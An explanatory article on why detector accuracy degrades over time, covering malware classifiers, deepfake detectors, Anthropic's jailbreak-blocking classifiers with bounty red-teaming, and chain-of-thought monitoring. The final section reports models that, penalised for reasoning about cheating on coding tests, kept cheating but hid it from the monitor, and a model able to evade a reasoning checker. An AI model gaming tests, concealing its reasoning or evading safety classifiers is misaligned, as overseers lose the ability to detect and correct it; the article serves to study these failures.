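In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued that such scores came from unrealistic tests. They ran two well-known classifiers, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of which were malware. The table shows how the F1 scores depended on the apps' dates.

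| Training and test apps | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new apps mixed at random | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Test of how well the classifier detects past malware | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malware and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Much malware comes in families of closely related programs. If a researcher mixes three years of apps and splits them at random into training and test sets, most families in the test set also have members in the training set, so the classifier only has to recognise programs similar to those it was trained on. In real use, it also has to detect families that didn't exist when its training ended. If the malware and harmless apps come from different periods, a classifier can appear to detect malware by telling old apps from new ones, because Android gains new functions over time.

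The proportion of malware in the test also affects the score. MaMaDroid's published score of 0.99 came from a test with 86% malware. When Pendlebury and colleagues used 90% malware in both training and testing, the two classifiers scored 0.94 and 0.96 even though the training apps predated the test apps. But a rule that flags every app would score 0.95 on that test, because 90% of its flags would be right and it would miss no malware. The same rule would score 0.18 on a test with 10% malware.

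The scores of 0.58 and 0.32 are for classifiers that nobody updated for two years. Regular retraining should help, but an extended version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

### Labels that change

Malware researchers often take their labels from VirusTotal, a service that scans each file with about 70 antivirus products. Pendlebury and colleagues counted an app as harmless if no product flagged it and as malicious if at least four did. They left out the apps in between, about 13% of the collection they drew on.

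These labels change as antivirus companies update their products. A new malicious program may have no detections on its first day and dozens a few months later. Pendlebury and colleagues cite Miller and colleagues' finding that detections settle after about a year, which is one reason they used no apps from after 2016. A developer who trains on first-day labels therefore gets one-sided label noise, concentrated in the newest malware, which the classifier most needs to learn.

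Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) reduced this problem in *EMBER2024* by rechecking each file's detections at least 90 days after it first appeared on VirusTotal. They collected more than 3.2 million files, including Windows programs, Android apps and PDFs, that first appeared there between September 2023 and December 2024. They labelled a file harmless if no product flagged it and malicious if at least five unrelated products did, and discarded the rest.

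Malware that still had no detections at the second check would count as harmless, so some of a classifier's apparent false positives on this dataset may be correct detections. Discarding the disputed files also makes the test easier than real use, where an antivirus program has to classify those files too.

### Files that antivirus products missed

Joyce and colleagues trained a standard classifier on the first 52 weeks of files and tested it on the next 12. It caught 94.48% of the malware at a false positive rate of 1%. If one file in 1,000 were malicious, about 91% of the classifier's alarms at that setting would be false. Joyce and colleagues note that many uses need a false positive rate below 0.1%.

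They also set aside 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal had initially detected. The classifier did much worse on these. The probability that it scored a random malicious file below a random harmless one rose from at most 0.5% in the ordinary test to 4.6%. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) also describes the drop in performance on these files as substantial.

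The dataset allows a rare comparison between malware that is merely new and malware that has evaded detection. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision as the threshold falls and the classifier catches more malware. All three tests use the same 303,000 harmless files.

| Malicious files in the test | Number | Share of all test files | Area under the curve |
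|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 303,000 | 50% | 0.997 |
| From families absent from the training data | 2,709 | 0.9% | 0.90 |
| Missed at first by every antivirus product | 6,315 | 2.0% | 0.57 |

Precision falls as malware becomes rarer, so the first row isn't comparable with the others. Comparing the last two rows shows that the files that had evaded antivirus products got the lower score, even though they made up a larger share of the test, which should have raised the score.

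Their age doesn't explain the low score either, because these files came from all 64 weeks and many were no newer than the training data. More likely, whatever hid them from antivirus products also hid them from the classifier, which was trained on those products' later verdicts. Joyce and colleagues had not tuned the classifier, so 0.57 is a baseline for other researchers, not an accuracy ceiling.

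### Deepfakes in contests and in circulation

Deepfakes are images, videos or recordings that AI has generated or altered, often to show people doing or saying things they never did. In Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, 2,114 teams submitted programs to detect them. According to *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020), a public test ranked the teams during the contest, and a hidden test of 10,000 videos, some from outside the contest's own collection, decided the final result. Teams that did well on the public test also tended to do well on the hidden one.

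The contest scored each program by log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the program gave to the correct answer. Lower is better, and a program that answers "50%" for every video scores 0.69. On the hidden test, 40% of submissions scored worse than that.

Some of those detectors may still have been right most of the time, because log loss heavily penalizes overconfidence. A detector that classifies 90% of videos correctly but always assigns its answer a probability of 99.9% also scores 0.69. The survey *Countering Malicious DeepFakes* (2021) reports that the best entries performed very well on the contest's own videos.

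A later contest had one track for making deepfakes and another for detecting them. *DFGC 2022* (2022) reports that most detectors missed fakes more often than they wrongly flagged real material. The organisers took this as a sign that unfamiliar kinds of fake often go undetected.

In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on material that people had encountered online. They collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that users of social media or TrueMedia.org, a free detection service, had flagged as possibly fake in 2024. For each kind of material, the table shows the best freely available detector, followed by the best commercial one.

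| Material | Free detector, AUC on its original tests | Same detector, AUC on 2024 material | Best commercial detector, AUC | Best commercial detector, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 78% |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 89% |
| Images | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 82% |

Chandra and colleagues report that the free detectors' AUC fell by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, although the scores they list for individual video detectors give an average fall of about 41%. Most of the detectors did little better than guessing.

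The material was probably harder than average, since people tend to ask a detection service about things they can't judge themselves. The commercial audio result may also be too high. When no source could settle whether a recording was fake, the labellers called it fake only if they heard signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors agreed. The recordings labelled fake were therefore more likely to be ones that such detectors already recognise.

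The labellers disagreed with a second check on fewer than 10% of items, so Chandra and colleagues argue that detectors should be able to reach at least 90% accuracy. But the labellers could search the web for the original video or read a fact-checker's report, while a detector had only the file. A detector with the same access might reach 90%, but the ceiling could be lower without it.

### New generators or deliberate evasion?

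A detector can fail on a deepfake because a new generator leaves different traces, which is drift, or because the deepfake's maker altered it to get past detectors, which is evasion. Retraining on the new material can help distinguish the two causes. If the cause is drift, the detector should improve and stay improved until the next generator appears, whereas makers who are evading detection will respond to the retrained detector.

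Chandra and colleagues found good evidence of drift. Two of the free video detectors were on average 21.3% less accurate on videos that appeared to come from diffusion models, a newer type of generator, than on other videos. After further training on part of the 2024 collection, the gap shrank to 5.4%. The same training raised the best free detector's accuracy to 75% for video and 86% for audio, both 3 points below the best commercial detectors. Better training data may therefore explain much of the commercial detectors' lead. However, the training and test material both came from 2024, so these results don't show how accurate the retrained detectors would be on video and audio from the next year's generators.

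Videos with an altered object or place instead of an altered face remained hard to detect after retraining, probably because most video detectors look for altered faces. More training data of the same kind won't help much if the detector ignores the altered part of the picture.

Background music reduced the accuracy of retrained audio detectors by 18%, and they missed more fakes. People who make deepfakes often add music, but they may do so for effect rather than to evade detectors. Detectors also did 35% worse on silent clips. Chandra and colleagues had cut the recordings into four-second pieces to suit the free detectors, and silent pieces of fake and real recordings may be indistinguishable. If so, the classes overlap, and the remedy is to judge longer pieces.

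*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a test by the identity-checking company Sumsub, which found that simple changes in quality defeat most free detectors. Someone trying to evade detection could make such changes, but so could a website that compresses every upload. The paper also cites a collection of images that had fooled people, on which leading detectors did little better than chance.

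*Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (2026) describes a contest that focused on this weakness and took precautions against tuning detectors to the test. The organisers released the public test videos or images only 24 hours before the deadline, allowed one submission, and then ran the leading detectors themselves on a second, secret test. The rankings hardly changed, so the leaders probably hadn't tuned their detectors to the public test. As with corrected answer keys, a stable ranking is little evidence of how accurate the detectors would be on next year's fakes.

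### Screening a chatbot's traffic

Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, such as those for help making chemical weapons. A jailbreak is a way of asking that gets past this training, and a universal jailbreak works for most questions on a subject. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, added two separate classifiers to block jailbreaks. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the chatbot writes it and can stop it partway through.

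The classifiers learn from examples that language models write. Anthropic's staff draw up a "constitution", which lists permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and restricted content, such as help with obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model then writes requests and answers of each kind, and other programs translate, paraphrase and disguise them. To cover a new danger, the developer can edit the list and generate new examples, whereas malware researchers wait months for labels to settle.

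In automated tests, the classifiers raised Claude's refusal rate for new jailbreak attempts from 14% to more than 95%. They also increased refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the system by 23.7%.

The average share of dangerous questions blocked is a poor guide to the most serious attacks, because a universal jailbreak that works for one question will probably work for the others. If each question instead had a separate 5% chance of getting through, someone who needed answers to ten of them would almost never get all ten. Sharma and colleagues also invited 405 people to look for universal jailbreaks and offered up to $15,000 for one. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

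That result doesn't apply directly to the classifiers with the low refusal rate, because it comes from tests of an earlier prototype that refused far more requests. The 95% and the 0.38 points come from a later version.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested the older design and three newer ones in the same way. In the table, an attack counts as serious if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

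| System | Computing cost compared with older design | Serious attacks found per million attempts | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

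Reading the request and the answer together helps because some answers look harmless on their own. The request gives the classifier more information, as headers do for a spam filter. The last two systems save computation by running a light check on every exchange and sending only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more computation.

The first-stage check in the last system is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the chatbot computes anyway while writing its answer. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the system combined the probe's score with the classifier's. In a separate experiment, a similar combination missed fewer attacks than either part alone, because the two tended to make different mistakes.

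The last system's lead in robustness is uncertain. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on it and found one serious attack in 198,000 attempts. If it were only as robust as the system in the row above, they would have found 1.7 serious attacks on average, and one or none almost half the time. The evidence that it saves computing is much stronger. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version in the third row, but only with substantial effort.

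The last column counts all refusals, including justified ones, so it isn't a false positive rate, but the two are almost equal if nearly all users are innocent. At a million requests a day, a refusal rate of 0.05% would mean 500 refusals. If ten of the million requests were real attempts to get dangerous information and the system refused all ten, only 2% of its refusals would be justified.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%. Most of the drop in refusals therefore came before the new designs.

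An attacker who disguises a harmful request to get past the classifiers may receive a worse answer, just as a spammer who has to remove a link sends a less effective message. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% when Cunningham and colleagues applied one kind of disguise, and to 49% when they applied another. The difference between the two suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

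### Adaptation without intent

A classifier's targets can adapt to it even if nobody is trying to evade it. Suppose a platform's detector finds and removes 950 of 1,000 deepfakes. It misses all 50 that remain in circulation, so it would score zero if tested on them.

Training can have a similar effect. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use other models as classifiers to check this reasoning for signs of cheating, such as a plan to pass a programming test without solving the problem. If a developer lowers a model's training score whenever the classifier detects cheating, training also favours reasoning whose signs of cheating the classifier misses.

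Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets 1 point for passing a task. Honest work passes 60% of the time, so it earns 0.6 points on average, while a shortcut always passes. The developer subtracts 0.5 points whenever the model's written reasoning mentions a shortcut. Mentioned shortcuts then earn 0.5 points and unmentioned ones earn 1. Training makes higher-scoring behaviour more common, so unmentioned shortcuts spread even if the model has no plan to deceive. If the penalty instead applied to every shortcut, both kinds would earn 0.5 points and honest work would earn more.

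OpenAI saw this happen when its researchers used GPT-4o to monitor a more advanced model's reasoning during coding tasks, according to Live Science's *Punishing AI doesn't stop it from lying and cheating*. When they penalised the model for reasoning about cheating, it kept cheating, but the cheating no longer showed in its reasoning.

This can happen even if models are bad at controlling their reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a March 2026 study in which researchers told models to follow rules in their reasoning, such as avoiding a particular word. Most models complied less than 10% of the time, and GPT-5.4 Thinking did so 0.3% of the time on long passages. Training can still change what a model writes because it adjusts the model's weights directly, without relying on the model to follow an instruction.

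However, deliberate evasion may be getting easier. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi writes that Google's safety report on this October 2026 model shows it can often get past a checker of its reasoning when it has an incentive to, though its performance on hard tasks suffers.

Google's report, which thezvi quotes, says the company avoids using its checkers' verdicts as a training signal and instead uses them to find and repair training tasks that allow shortcuts. In the invented example, that would mean changing the task so a shortcut no longer passes. Honest work would then earn the most points, and the model's reasoning would remain useful as evidence.
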